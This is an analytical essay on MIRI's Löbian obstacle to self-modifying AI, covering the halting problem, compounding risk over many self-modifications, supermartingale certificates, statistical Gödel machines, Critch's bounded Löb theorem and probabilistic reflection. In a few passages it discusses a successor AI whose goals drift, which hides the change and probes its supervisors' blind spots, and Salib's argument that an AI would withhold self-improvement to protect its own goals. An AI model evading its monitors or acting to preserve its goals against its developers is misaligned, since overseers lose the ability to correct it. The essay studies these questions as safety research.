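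The failure of this proof exposes the weak point of the numbered argument, though it does not rule out other proofs, and probabilistic reasoners have self-reference paradoxes of their own. The obstacle follows if endorsement must hold without exception, but practical reasoners may not need that kind of endorsement. They surely need endorsement that is right most of the time, but Löb's theorem does not show that this weaker kind causes any trouble. Repairing the argument would require a new theorem about the weaker kind. Christiano said in 2013 that probability "softens the impossibility proofs, but we still lack possibility proofs".

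The obstacle could also arise in a mostly probabilistic system if one part of it uses logic, even if the rest does not resemble formal proof. In the interview, Fallenstein expected a safe self-improving AI to prove theorems about how its code would behave on ideal hardware, then use probability to allow for faults in the real hardware, but not to use logic to reason about chairs. Muehlhauser objected that formal verification scales badly, partly because it takes people so much work to specify what a complicated program should do. Fallenstein answered that a machine would not tire of long chains of boring lemmas, and that designers could give it intuitions about code that translate easily into proofs. Even if Fallenstein is right, Löb's theorem limits only what the logical part can prove, and the rest of the system could still approve the next version on other grounds.

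### Diagonalisation outside logic

The adviser expected future agents to rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb. Soares replied in part that *diagonalisation* is not specific to logic-based systems. Diagonalisation defeats a general method by building a case that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite.

Turing's halting problem is the standard example from computing. Suppose a program H can always correctly determine whether any other program will eventually stop. A programmer can then write a program D that runs H on D's own code. D runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". Either way H is wrong about D, so no such H can exist. The argument does not depend on H using axioms or proofs, so it would also apply if H were a neural network that always gave a definite answer.

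Fallenstein mentioned several related arguments, including Tarski's theorem that a powerful formal language cannot define which of its own sentences are true, and Cantor's proof that some infinite sets are larger than others. Similar arguments also defeat naive probabilistic reasoning. Fallenstein therefore doubted that switching to probabilities would automatically solve the problem, and saw "a decent chance" that insights from work on proofs would still apply.

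If the argument is sound, any sufficiently expressive reasoner will answer some questions about itself wrongly or not at all. It does not follow that "should I approve this successor?" is one of them. H fails on D, but D was written specifically to make H fail. Proof-based agents do have trouble with the question of whether to approve a successor. For any other kind of reasoner, someone has to find out which questions it fails on.

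### When the ideal cannot exist

Soares also wrote to the adviser that real agents will use heuristics, but that if the heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, they probably won't work too well either.

The halting problem is a good test of this argument because Turing proved that no perfect halting checker exists, yet programmers have useful imperfect ones. A typical checker looks for a quantity that gets smaller each time a loop runs and cannot get smaller forever. If a loop counts down from 100 to zero, the checker reports that it stops. Another loop might search through every proof in ZF set theory and stop if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, that loop runs forever, but by Gödel's theorem a checker that reasons in ZF cannot prove this, so a well-designed one answers "don't know".

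Such a tool can avoid wrong answers entirely by sometimes answering "don't know", and still handle a great deal of ordinary software. The programs it cannot handle are often ones that nobody needs, and a programmer who gets a "don't know" can usually rewrite the loop. So an approximation to an impossible ideal can work very well. Soares said only "probably", so one counterexample does not refute him, but his argument needs the further premise that the cases that make the ideal impossible will also arise often when the approximation is used.

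The Löbian obstacle may satisfy that premise for agents that use proofs. A halting checker is still useful if it answers "don't know" about strange loops, but an agent that gives that answer about every successor as strong as itself has failed at its main task. This is the best point in favour of Soares's argument. But a probabilistic reasoner can give up certainty instead of completeness. It can approve a successor with 99 percent confidence, and whether that is enough depends on how many successors it will have to approve.

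The halting problem also supports Soares's more modest claim in the same passage that designers of heuristics should know what separates reliable self-reference from the kind that fails. A programmer who didn't know Turing's theorem might build a checker that always answers yes or no, and it would sometimes be wrong. Programmers who know the theorem include a third answer, "unknown". Studying an impossible ideal can therefore improve practical tools, even if the impossibility itself does them little harm.

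### Perfect chess and a convenient language

Yudkowsky's best-known defence of the work compared it to chess. With unlimited computing power, a program could follow every possible line of play to the end and choose the best move. A practical player such as Deep Blue works very differently. But in the 2013 post he argued that people who cannot even describe the unlimited program must be confused about the rules of chess or about what it means for a computer to play it, and have no hope of building a practical player. Likewise, people who cannot say how an agent with unlimited computing power could approve its successor must be a long way from building a stable self-modifying AI.

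Soares and Fallenstein cite an 1836 essay by Edgar Allan Poe about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe knew about Charles Babbage's calculating machine, in which each step follows necessarily from the one before. In chess no move follows necessarily from the position, so Poe concluded that no mere mechanism could play it. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine could play chess by searching a tree of possible moves and replies. Poe was missing this idea, so a faster machine would not have helped him.

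This comparison concerns what designers need to understand. If it is sound, they should solve the idealised problem before they trust a practical system, but it gives no reason to think that practical systems will run into the Löbian obstacle. People played excellent chess for centuries before anyone described a game tree, and a machine might likewise judge its successors well even if no one has a theory of how it does so.

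The two ideals also differ in whether they can exist. A finite but impossibly long search would find a perfect chess strategy, which a practical program can approximate, but no consistent agent can prove its own soundness, however fast it runs. Researchers who fail to describe such an agent may be missing an idea, as Poe was, or they may have chosen the wrong goal. MIRI's later work on probabilistic reasoning makes sense as a search for a better ideal, but the comparison with chess does not show that one exists. Yudkowsky himself wrote that nobody could be certain the analogy held.

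Yudkowsky's other remarks are hard to reconcile with a strong claim that the limits carry over to other reasoners. In the comments he denied that the Löb problem was "carved upon the tombstones of worlds". He saw it as a precise example of standard methods going wrong, which gave researchers somewhere to start. In a 2016 email that Soares published with his own comments on the reviews, Yudkowsky predicted that the techniques people eventually use in a safe AI will have very simple cores, and that "complicated aspects will not carry over to real AIs later".

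Soares gave a practical reason for using logic. To study a reasoner that is uncertain about programs, researchers need a way to write down claims such as "this program outputs 7". Mathematicians already have a well-developed language for this, so MIRI used it and then looked for ways to attach probabilities to the claims. Soares said he would happily switch to better tools when they appeared.

This is a good reason to start with logic, and it does not require advanced AI to resemble a theorem prover. Because it does not, it cannot support the claim that limits on proof carry over to other reasoners. A difficulty in a logical model may come from the problem itself or from the language used to model it. Researchers can find out which by changing the language and seeing whether the difficulty remains.

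### Local reasoning and rival models

In the 2013 comments, Jacob Steinhardt, then a Stanford graduate student in statistics and machine learning, doubted that an AI would need to prove its self-modifications safe, or that it could. He thought mathematical logic somewhat clouded the issue. He expected that whatever version of probability suited limited computers would "behave locally rather than globally", and that this would avoid most problems of self-reference. He apologised for how vague this intuition was and did not develop it there.

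For example, a reasoner might become more confident in an update as the new disc routine passes its tests, then the new memory manager, and so on. It never uses a principle about all of its own conclusions, so it never makes the general endorsement from which Löb's theorem starts. If practical reasoners work like this, robust reasoning doesn't resemble logic in the way the argument requires. But some decisions about successors are hard to make this way. A successor will reach conclusions on subjects its parent has never considered, and a parent that hands over control is relying on those conclusions too. The parent might treat the successor's past conclusions as a sample of its future ones, but it would then need evidence that the sample is representative.

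Steinhardt also thought that most of the problems MIRI was working on were prerequisites for any AI, and that researchers would solve them as a side effect of more fundamental work. He still thought it reasonable for MIRI to follow its own intuitions, since a field makes progress when people with different intuitions pursue different programmes.

Jonah Sinick, the commenter who thought the proof-based model might be only one of about 10^10 models, described some others. He said one could model a self-improving AI on the Chinese economy, or on a chess program that keeps statistics on which ways of scoring a position win more games and adjusts its scoring to match. His best guess was that the first general AI would have many interacting specialised modules, like a human mind, and no mathematically defined goal. He thought researchers should wait until they had a better idea of what that AI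 would look like.

Yudkowsky replied that the argument from the number of models would also imply that no AI research of the previous sixty years could have been useful to later researchers, since every new program is unique. But ideas generalise from one design to another. He added that he would be interested in a paper on how one economy could build another while all its prices still derived from the same set of basic ones.

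Yudkowsky is right that the number of possible designs matters little, because a result that depends on a feature shared by half of them is relevant to that half, however many there are. But Sinick's chess program is a good example of a system that can modify itself without meeting the obstacle. It improves by comparing win rates, without having to assess whether its future judgements are true. This works because it plays thousands of games and losing one does no harm. Systems whose mistakes are serious or permanent cannot test their own changes as safely.

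### Where the reasoning happens

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, distinguished top-level reasoning from subsystem reasoning. *Top-level reasoning* is the reasoning a system does in ways its designers understand. The top level produces *subsystem reasoning*, which the designers do not understand by default. In AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, the search through possible moves and the training method are top-level reasoning. Whatever the trained network does internally to pick out promising moves is subsystem reasoning.

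Suppose an AI system must decide whether to install a new version of itself. If its designers wrote the rule for approval, they can check whether the rule assumes that everything the new version concludes is true. If a trained network makes the decision, there may be no such rule to check. The network could still trust the new version too much or too little, but its designers would have trouble telling whether self-reference was part of the cause.

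The adviser who doubted that anyone would understand practical AI in a principled way was in effect predicting that the important reasoning would happen in subsystems. MIRI largely agreed that this was the default. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, a speaker on MIRI's side said the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower algorithms, which would be very different from what someone would build with safety in mind from the beginning. Soares wrote in 2016 that he did not think he and the advisers disagreed about the default. He thought they disagreed about how hard it is to align a very capable AI (make it pursue what people want) without a principled understanding of its reasoning. They may also have disagreed about whether basic research could change which kind of advanced AI comes first.

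The two sides mostly agreed about logic but disagreed about engineering strategy. MIRI wanted the important reasoning to happen at the top level, where designers could use a theory of self-trust. It saw the prospect of opaque systems as a reason to do the research, while the adviser saw it as a reason to expect that nobody would use the results. Designers can also combine the two approaches by training a network and writing a simple approval rule around it. They can then decide what kind of endorsement the rule contains, and a rule that accepts test scores as evidence contains no proof of soundness.

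### Dewey's estimate

Dewey (2017), who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, put numbers on doubts of this kind in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. His estimates covered MIRI's whole programme of describing good reasoning and decision-making from first principles, in which reasoning about successors was one topic among several. If the programme matured and researchers did relatively little other work on alignment, he gave it about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems around the time advanced AI became possible. Allowing for other research, he lowered the estimate to around 10 percent, which he considered the relevant figure for decisions.

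Much of his doubt was about whether the theory would apply to real AI systems. He had found no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to fix or explain a problem in a real system. The closest existing theories were Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction, and AIXI, an ideal agent based on it. Neither seemed to have been applicable to real systems, although two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work. He also thought it plausible that real systems could only approximate MIRI's axioms and would lose most of the desirable properties as a result, though he said he had not gathered evidence on this.

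Soares expected an approximation to inherit the faults of its ideal, while Dewey feared that it would not inherit the virtues. These views are in some tension, because if approximations differ from their ideals as much as Dewey suggested, a practical reasoner may also escape the Löbian obstacle. Neither described a particular approximation in enough detail to show which properties it would keep.

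Another of Dewey's reasons was that few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work, even though several were enthusiastic about other topics MIRI had proposed. He considered whether MIRI's position outside academia explained this, since he believed philosophers had undervalued its work on decision theory for a similar reason. But the reviewers in 2016 had mostly understood the papers, and some had found parts of them impressive, so he thought poor communication was unlikely to be the whole explanation. He also saw more promise in training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, which would leave little for MIRI's programme to add if it worked.

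He thought it very likely that some of what he had written was mistaken, and colleagues and MIRI staff had disagreed with parts of a draft. He also said that much of his remaining credence came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the machine learning of 2017. The most capable systems since then have been large trained neural networks, so this possibility now supports less credence than it did.

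The 10 percent is not an estimate of whether the carry-over claim is true. Dewey wrote that the most compelling case he knew for the programme did not depend on any particular way an AI might fail. According to that argument, people who build advanced AI without understanding how it should reason will make many mistakes in its design, and even a minor one could be catastrophic. Someone can accept this and think the Löbian obstacle will never affect a real system, or expect the obstacle to be real and still give the research a low chance of helping, because a solution might arrive too late or require too many resources to use.

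### Four cases for the research

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, surveyed the reasons people had given for this research and sorted them into four cases. They found that supporters and critics often had different reasons in mind.

| Case | What the research would provide | A reply |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge, for example about how flawed decision procedures fail | The same knowledge could speed up the development of dangerous AI |
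| Deconfusion | Clearer ideas about agents and reasoning, with or without an exact theory | Other research also clarifies ideas, and an inexact theory may be too remote from practice to help |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one advanced system that people understand | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory, or the theory may be too costly to apply |
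| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any advanced system will do | No such theory may exist, and one that did might still not make systems safe |

Supporters who make the incidental utility case claim only that the research has some value. The other three cases are meant to show that it is the most important safety research. Rice and Manheim summarize that conclusion as requiring that AI safety matters, that safety research based on machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and that deconfusion, precise specification or prediction succeeds. They do not list the claim that limits on proof carry over to other reasoners as a requirement.

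Rice and Manheim use a formula to distinguish precise specification from prediction. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict satisfactorily how the advanced system x will act. Precise specification requires a theory that makes P(x) true for *some* x. Prediction requires one that makes it true for *every* x, including systems that other people build by methods nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had used prediction to justify the research, though John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had. They thought some critics, including Dewey, seemed to attribute the prediction argument to MIRI anyway.

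The adviser's sentence about practical robust reasoners may be a similar misreading, because it makes a claim about every such reasoner, or at least the most natural ones, and MIRI did not need a claim that broad. Researchers who want to build one system that approves its successors for reasons people can follow must deal with the obstacle in that system, whether or not it arises in others. With this narrower aim, however, the research is useful only if someone builds a system of that kind, which the adviser and Dewey both thought unlikely.

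## How much confidence a long series of self-modifications needs

Engineers would have a strong reason to build an AI that approves its successors by proof if nothing weaker could give them enough confidence. Fallenstein relied on this premise in an exchange with Steinhardt after the 2013 interview, agreeing that ordinary human reasoning does not run into Löb's theorem but doubting that it could reach the confidence a self-modifying AI needs. If Fallenstein's doubt is right, practical reasoners would meet the Löbian obstacle indirectly, because they would need proofs to get through a long series of changes safely.

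### A billion changes

In the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky described the goal as an AI that can make "a billion successive self-modifications" with no significant independent chance of critical failure at each one. If each of N changes has an independent probability p of causing a disaster, the probability of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose each change independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster passes one half after about 693,000 changes. After a billion, the chance of having avoided disaster is about e^−1000, or 1 in 10^434. To keep the total risk over a billion changes under 1 percent, the risk per change has to be below about 1 in 100 billion, and nobody could confirm a rate that low just by watching changes succeed.

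| Number of changes | Total risk at one in a million per change | Risk per change that keeps the total near 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 1 in 100 billion |

The near-certain disaster in the middle column depends on the changes failing independently. If a billion changes all rely on one assumption that has a one-in-a-million chance of being false, they fail together or not at all, and the total risk stays at one in a million. The last column holds either way, because the total risk can never exceed the sum of the separate risks.

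Yudkowsky's case for proof depends on the difference between a single risk shared by all the changes and a new risk added by each one. If there is a 1 percent chance that the axioms are false or that the engineers wrote down the wrong definition of safety, the total risk over a billion proved changes is still about 1 percent, leaving hardware faults aside, because they all share that possible mistake. Yudkowsky allowed that the eventual solution might not use theorems, though he thought it might still have "logic-like properties".

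### Risks that fall with each change

Sinick pointed out that the risk can fall with each change. If it is 1 percent for the first change, 0.1 percent for the second, 0.01 percent for the third and so on, the total risk stays under 2 percent however many changes follow. But the risk has to fall fast enough for the total to stay small. If change number n carries a risk of 1 percent divided by n², the total never reaches 1.7 percent. If the risk is 1 percent divided by n, the total is about 19 percent after a billion changes and approaches 100 percent if the series never ends.

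Another commenter asked how the risks could drop if they were independent. Independent events can have different probabilities, but something would still have to make the risks drop. The commenter could imagine that only if people or lesser AIs solved many problems for the system over a long period, which seemed implausible. Sinick answered that China's economy had stagnated for a long time and now grew much more reliably, and he expected AI to become more stable in a similar way. The analogy doesn't explain what would make AI more stable. One possible mechanism is that each successor is a better engineer than its predecessor and catches more errors, but that works only while catching errors remains one of the successors' goals.

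Extreme reliability is also still necessary if the risk falls with each change. In Sinick's series, the risk reaches 1 in 100 billion at the tenth change. To keep the total risk to 1 percent over a billion changes, an AI has to average a risk of about 1 in 100 billion per change. If it accepts more risk than that at the start, it has to accept less later.

A stricter standard also rejects more good changes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, models a classifier that accepts or rejects each proposed change using features that safe and unsafe changes partly share. δₙ is the chance that it accepts an unsafe change at step n, and TPRₙ is the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires the δₙ to have a finite sum, so that total risk is limited, and the TPRₙ to have an infinite sum, so that improvement never stops. No such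 classifier can meet both requirements if δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1.

The conflict also appears in finite runs. In one case Scrivens considers, the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart. With a million proposals and δₙ adding up to 1, the best possible classifier accepts about 87 changes even if every proposal is safe. With a billion proposals and a total of 0.01, it accepts about six.

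A method that proves safety can avoid the conflict. Scrivens's verifier starts from a version that engineers have checked and found safe by some margin m. It uses an upper bound, L, on how much the system's behaviour can change per unit of distance its parameters move, and accepts any version whose parameters are within m/L of the starting version's. It never accepts an unsafe version, and in Scrivens's comparison it accepts about 500,000 of a million safe ones.

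This supports Yudkowsky's premise, but less strongly than it might seem from the numbers. All the accepted versions lie close to the original, so half a million acceptances may add up to little improvement. To go further, someone has to check a new starting version. In a test on the language model GPT-2, Scrivens estimated L from samples instead of proving it, and "safe" meant only that a standard measure of prediction error stayed below twice its starting value. The impossibility result also assumes that safe and unsafe changes stay equally hard to tell apart, but a reasoner could run more tests as the stakes rise. Scrivens notes that a classifier may be good enough for runs of up to about 100 changes.

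### A score that does not fall on average

Steinhardt proposed another way to link failures, using a *martingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. For example, a gambler's chip count is a martingale if he bets one chip at a time on a fair coin. If he starts with 99 chips and stops on reaching 0 or 100, he has an even chance of losing each bet and the game lasts 99 bets on average, but his chance of losing everything is only 1 percent.

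Wei Dai asked what the quantity would be for an AI, and Fallenstein worked out a possible answer. Let Xₜ be a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the AI at time t, where 0 means a permanent disaster. Let Iₜ be the information available at that time, and suppose that the score never falls in expectation:

E[Xₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] ≥ Xₜ.

Then for any later time u,

Xₜ ≤ E[Xᵤ | Iₜ] ≤ P(Xᵤ > 0 | Iₜ).

The left-hand inequality comes from applying the condition repeatedly. The right-hand one holds because the score is never above 1, so its average cannot exceed the probability that it is above 0. An AI with a score of 0.99 therefore has at least a 99 percent chance of never reaching disaster, however many changes it makes. Steinhardt added that such a score is usually called a submartingale. If 1 stands for disaster instead, the score must never rise in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale.

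Fallenstein objected, largely correctly, that this mostly restated the goal. If an AI faces a one-in-a-million risk at every step forever, its chance of survival shrinks towards zero, so the inequality forces its score to be zero from the start. The condition rules out constant independent risks without explaining how an AI could get rid of them. A suitable score also always exists, namely the probability, given everything known, that disaster never happens, but it is difficult to calculate.

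Steinhardt accepted that the proposal might be just a rephrasing, but he thought it suggested a useful rule. Under that rule, an AI could take a risk only when it expected to learn enough to reduce its later risks by at least as much. Another commenter could not see where the underlying statistical guarantees would come from, since every change of context might invalidate earlier tests.

Researchers have since made the idea practical for systems whose behaviour follows known equations. In *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023), Abate, Edwards and colleagues trained neural networks to compute a score that never rises in expectation before a program reaches a bad state. The starting score is then an upper limit on the chance of ever reaching that state. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extended the method to systems that change continuously, such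 as a pendulum that a neural network keeps upright. But after training, a computer still has to prove that the score meets the condition, so this version of Steinhardt's alternative relies on proof for its guarantee. It also requires known equations, which nobody has for a successor acting in the open world.

Statistical tests can be enough on their own for the narrower question of whether a change improves a fixed score. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lets a system adopt a change after it passes such a test, and sets a limit δ on the chance of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement. One way to stay within this limit is to allow test number k an error probability of δ/[k(k + 1)], because these probabilities add up to δ over an endless series. The guarantee holds even if earlier results influence later proposals.

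One of their tests is itself a supermartingale. It works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the change is an improvement. If the change isn't an improvement, the stake never grows in expectation, so it is unlikely to become very large. The system adopts the change only if the stake reaches 1 divided by the allowed error.

The stricter later tests need surprisingly few extra comparisons. With δ at 5 percent, a formula that Wu and colleagues give for a simpler test requires about 9,500 comparisons for a 90 percent chance of detecting a five-point gain at the first change, and about 54,000 at the billionth. But a score between 0 and 1 can't rise by that much a billion times. The average gain could be at most a billionth of the scale, and the formula requires around 10^20 comparisons to detect a gain that small.

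In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each, adopting changes after a brief screening let through at least one non-improving change in 76.5 percent of runs. Wu and colleagues' method let through none but needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5 percent test at each step, with no limit for the run as a whole, also let through none and needed slightly fewer evaluations than Wu and colleagues' method. This experiment therefore shows the value of testing but not of the overall limit.

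Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, prove a similar guarantee for agents that edit their own prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model. The error bounds for the steps add up over the run whether or not the steps are independent. As performance approaches the top of the scale, the remaining gains get smaller and can take more effort to verify.

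These guarantees concern average performance. A change can raise the average while introducing a rare disaster, and Wu and colleagues state that their result does not limit catastrophic losses. They also prevent any change from rewriting the evaluator, so the system never has to decide whether to trust a successor's way of judging changes, the decision that causes the Löbian obstacle.

### Tens of changes

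Christiano disputed the number of changes. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he argued that bugs are not catastrophic until AI does most of the work of designing AI, and that a few changes after that point are enough to make the earlier systems obsolete. Ten successive gains of 30 percent multiply efficiency by more than 13 (1.3^10). Even in the most extreme case, he thought people should talk about "tens" of changes, not billions. With ten changes, a total risk of 1 percent allows a risk of about 1 in 1,000 for each. Even a billionfold improvement takes only 79 steps of 30 percent, so his estimate also covers much larger gains.

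Developers can collect smaller changes into batches. Christiano estimated that waiting for a package that makes the system 30 percent faster would slow progress by less than 25 percent, because the system without the package still works at 1/1.3, or about 77 percent, of the speed it would have with it. A package may consist of a million edits, just as an ordinary software release contains many small features, but these aren't a million independent risks, because related changes tend to fail together.

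However, the number of changes depends on what counts as one. Steinhardt said in 2013 that almost any form of learning is a kind of self-modification. An AI that keeps learning while in use could make far more than tens of changes without becoming much more efficient. Hardly any of those updates could cause a disaster alone, but together they could gradually cause one. Batching the updates helps only if developers can hold them back and check them together.

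Christiano was also optimistic about checking new versions. The bugs that worried him most leave a program working almost exactly as intended but subtly change its goals, giving it a motive to hide the change. He thought developers could avoid these much more easily than bugs in general. Earlier versions can watch a new version work, and if it is only slightly more productive, they can follow its arguments and judge its results. He added that improbable corner cases cause the most trouble when an attacker is searching for them, which is generally not the case in AI design.

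Christiano's weakest assumption is that an unexpected situation is unlikely to make several supervising systems fail at once. Suppose that three supervisors each miss a dangerous change one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in 1,000, but if they have the same blind spot, all three miss it one time in ten. Older versions of one system share much of their code and training, so they are likely to share blind spots too. Christiano also relied on related changes failing together. For both claims to be true, the supervisors must differ in ways that related changes do not, and designers would have to arrange this deliberately. A successor with altered goals would also have a reason to look for the supervisors' blind spots, which weakens the claim that there is no attacker.

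### A mind that edits itself

Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of his own brain that edits itself to become superintelligent while trying to keep its values. It uses careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which of billions of mostly small changes are safe. Fallenstein expected the emulation to end up broken or with very different values, unless it realised how much confidence each change required and stopped well before a billion changes. Formally verified proofs were the only way Fallenstein knew for a human to become confident enough about most of the changes. A convincing argument that the emulation could succeed with ordinary reasoning would have moved Fallenstein towards thinking that the Löbian obstacle mattered less in practice.

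Steinhardt did not defend the emulation. He agreed, with some hedging, that even if human reasoning could not modify itself safely, its existence made it likely that some similar form of reasoning was both safe enough and not limited by Löb's theorem. Fallenstein thought this possible but not very likely, and asked how anyone would find such a form of reasoning. Steinhardt's main complaint was that MIRI had given no concrete example of the problem. Drawing on his experience with program verification, he argued that an AI could choose changes that were easy to check. Fallenstein replied that verification methods trace what one program does, so they cannot justify trust in a long line of successors.

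If Christiano is right about the numbers, an emulation that stops well short of a billion changes hasn't failed. It could group its edits into a few dozen packages, try each one on a copy and keep the original to judge the result. It is also unclear whether proof would work better, because nobody knows how to state a human brain's values formally.

An AI might have reason to stop even earlier. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) challenges the common view that a capable AI would improve itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal. An improved system with different goals would threaten the original AI for the same reasons it would threaten people. Training the successor on the same objective may not prevent this. Suppose that training rewards an AI for making paper clips and it comes to value bending metal. A successor with the same training might discover that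 casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. The original would regard this successor as a failure even though it made more paper clips. In a shorter forum version, Salib adds that a successor whose values had drifted would not want to change back.

Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to self-improve, to recognise the danger of doing so, and to align a successor with its own goals. Salib considers all six possible orders and argues that recognising the danger is easiest and alignment hardest. If the choice were left to AIs, progress would then pause at roughly human level until they solved alignment. Salib grants that people might keep improving AI regardless, and that running the same system on faster hardware is less risky. An AI that did not care about keeping its goals would also have no reason to wait, and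 one such AI would be enough to end the pause. Agents that now edit their own code do so because developers set them to, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what an AI would choose.

Salib's cautious AI would behave much like a proof-based agent, since both refuse to create a successor more capable than themselves. But Salib's AI refuses because it knows too little about the successor's goals. Better tools for examining trained networks could give it that knowledge, but they would not remove the Löbian obstacle that stops the proof-based agent. Christiano also expected that a well-calibrated AI might rightly decide against risky changes, and he saw falling behind less careful competitors as the main drawback. He thought AI with human-level reasoning could make successors reliable enough, which left open how much people would gain by starting that work early.

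## Self-reference problems in bounded and probabilistic reasoning

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length and conclusions that the reasoner treats as certain. A real machine stops searching for a proof at some point, and engineers like those Christiano describes accept a successor without being certain about it. Either difference might remove the Löbian obstacle.

### Proofs of limited length

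Early results about programs that prove things about one another allowed proofs of any length. According to MIRI, some readers objected to this and worried that some of the results would not carry over to finite computations. Andrew Critch, a MIRI researcher, knew people who expected them to carry over but had never seen a satisfactory proof, so he wrote one.

Write □ₙA for "A has a proof in T of at most n characters". Let p(k) be a claim about the whole number k, and let f(k) be a computable limit on proof length that grows with k. Critch (2016) showed that if T proves

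for every k, □ₙp(k) → p(k), where n = f(k),

then T also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The limit has to grow faster than any fixed multiple of log k, and faster still if T needs very long proofs to confirm that a finished proof passes the check.

The argument follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem but also counts the characters used. T proves one general statement about all k, which has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the characters needed to write k, and their number grows like log k. The whole proof therefore fits within the limit once k is large enough.

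The main example in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019) is FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma. Each player in this game does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and searches for a proof, of up to k characters, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other when k is large, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. To see why, let p(k) be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy". FairBot's code guarantees that if p(k) has a proof of up to k characters, then p(k) is true. This is the condition in Critch's theorem, which implies that p(k) is true for large k. With a small adjustment for the size of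 the opponent's code, two FairBots with different limits also cooperate. Critch adds that such agents never cooperate with an opponent that defects against them.

The same reasoning can produce bad outcomes. Suppose a program searches for a proof that it will defect, and defects if it finds one. This program also meets the condition, so it always defects if it can search through long enough proofs.

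Limiting the length of proofs helps somewhat when an agent chooses a successor. Suppose the successor to the operating system that must protect a file accepts only proofs of up to 1,000 characters. There are finitely many strings up to that length, so a proof in T can go through them all and show that none is a proof that wiping the disc is good. It follows trivially that *if* there were such a short proof, wiping would be good. The parent could not prove this step when proofs had no limit. Checking every string would take far too long, but the logician Pavel Pudlák found in the 1980s that much shorter proofs of this general kind exist. Their length still grows with the limit, so a parent with more room for proofs than its successor can approve it, but one with the same limit may not have enough room. No single proof can cover every limit, because by Critch's theorem T would then prove that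 wiping the disc is good.

In the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch suspected that the effect could also appear outside formal logic, even in neural networks designed for abstract reasoning, though he said this was much harder to make precise. In both of his kinds of program, confidence in a claim helps make the claim true. A trained network could have that property without using any axioms, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the property in a network that is judging whether an update is safe.

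### The probabilistic liar

Let P(A) be the probability that a reasoner gives to the sentence A. The reasoner is *coherent* if it gives theorems probability 1, gives equivalent sentences the same probability, and always satisfies

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

A coherent reasoner that is certain of A → B and certain of A is also certain of B.

Now imagine an update that reads the installer's confidence in it. Let G be the sentence "this update leaves the file intact". If P(G) is under one half, the update leaves the file alone, and otherwise it overwrites the file. The installer can read the code, so it is certain that

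G ↔ P(G) < 1/2.

G is a *probabilistic liar*, a relative of the sentence "this sentence is false". Gödel's method constructs such a sentence in any system that contains arithmetic and can express claims about P, so the problem arises even if no one writes a strange update.

Suppose the installer also has exact knowledge of its own probabilities, so that whenever P(A) = r, it is certain that P(A) = r. There are two cases:

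- If P(G) is under 1/2, the installer is certain that it is. It is therefore certain of G, so P(G) = 1, which is not under 1/2.
- If P(G) is 1/2 or more, the installer is certain of that too. It is therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) = 0, which is under 1/2.

No value of P(G) is possible. The contradiction follows from coherence and exact self-knowledge alone, so a reasoner doesn't avoid the paradoxes of self-reference just by using probabilities.

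### Self-knowledge within a margin

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a repair by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, and described it as a loophole in Tarski's theorem that a language cannot define its own truth. Their reasoner knows its own probabilities as precisely as anyone likes, but not exactly. For all rational numbers a and b, they require that

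if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

This is a *reflection principle*, a statement by which a reasoner endorses its own conclusions. Its intervals are open, meaning they exclude their endpoints.

If P(G) were 0.49, the installer would be certain that P(G) was under 1/2, and the contradiction would return. The same happens at 0.51. But if P(G) is exactly 1/2, the installer is certain only that it lies between 0.4999 and 0.5001, or in any other open interval around 1/2. It gives a probability of 1/2 to P(G) being slightly under 1/2. Since G is true exactly when P(G) is under 1/2, G should also have a probability of 1/2, and the contradiction disappears. Yudkowsky, in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), gave a version with a threshold of 30 percent, where the reasoner thinks there is about a 30 percent chance that its own probability for the sentence is slightly under 0.3.

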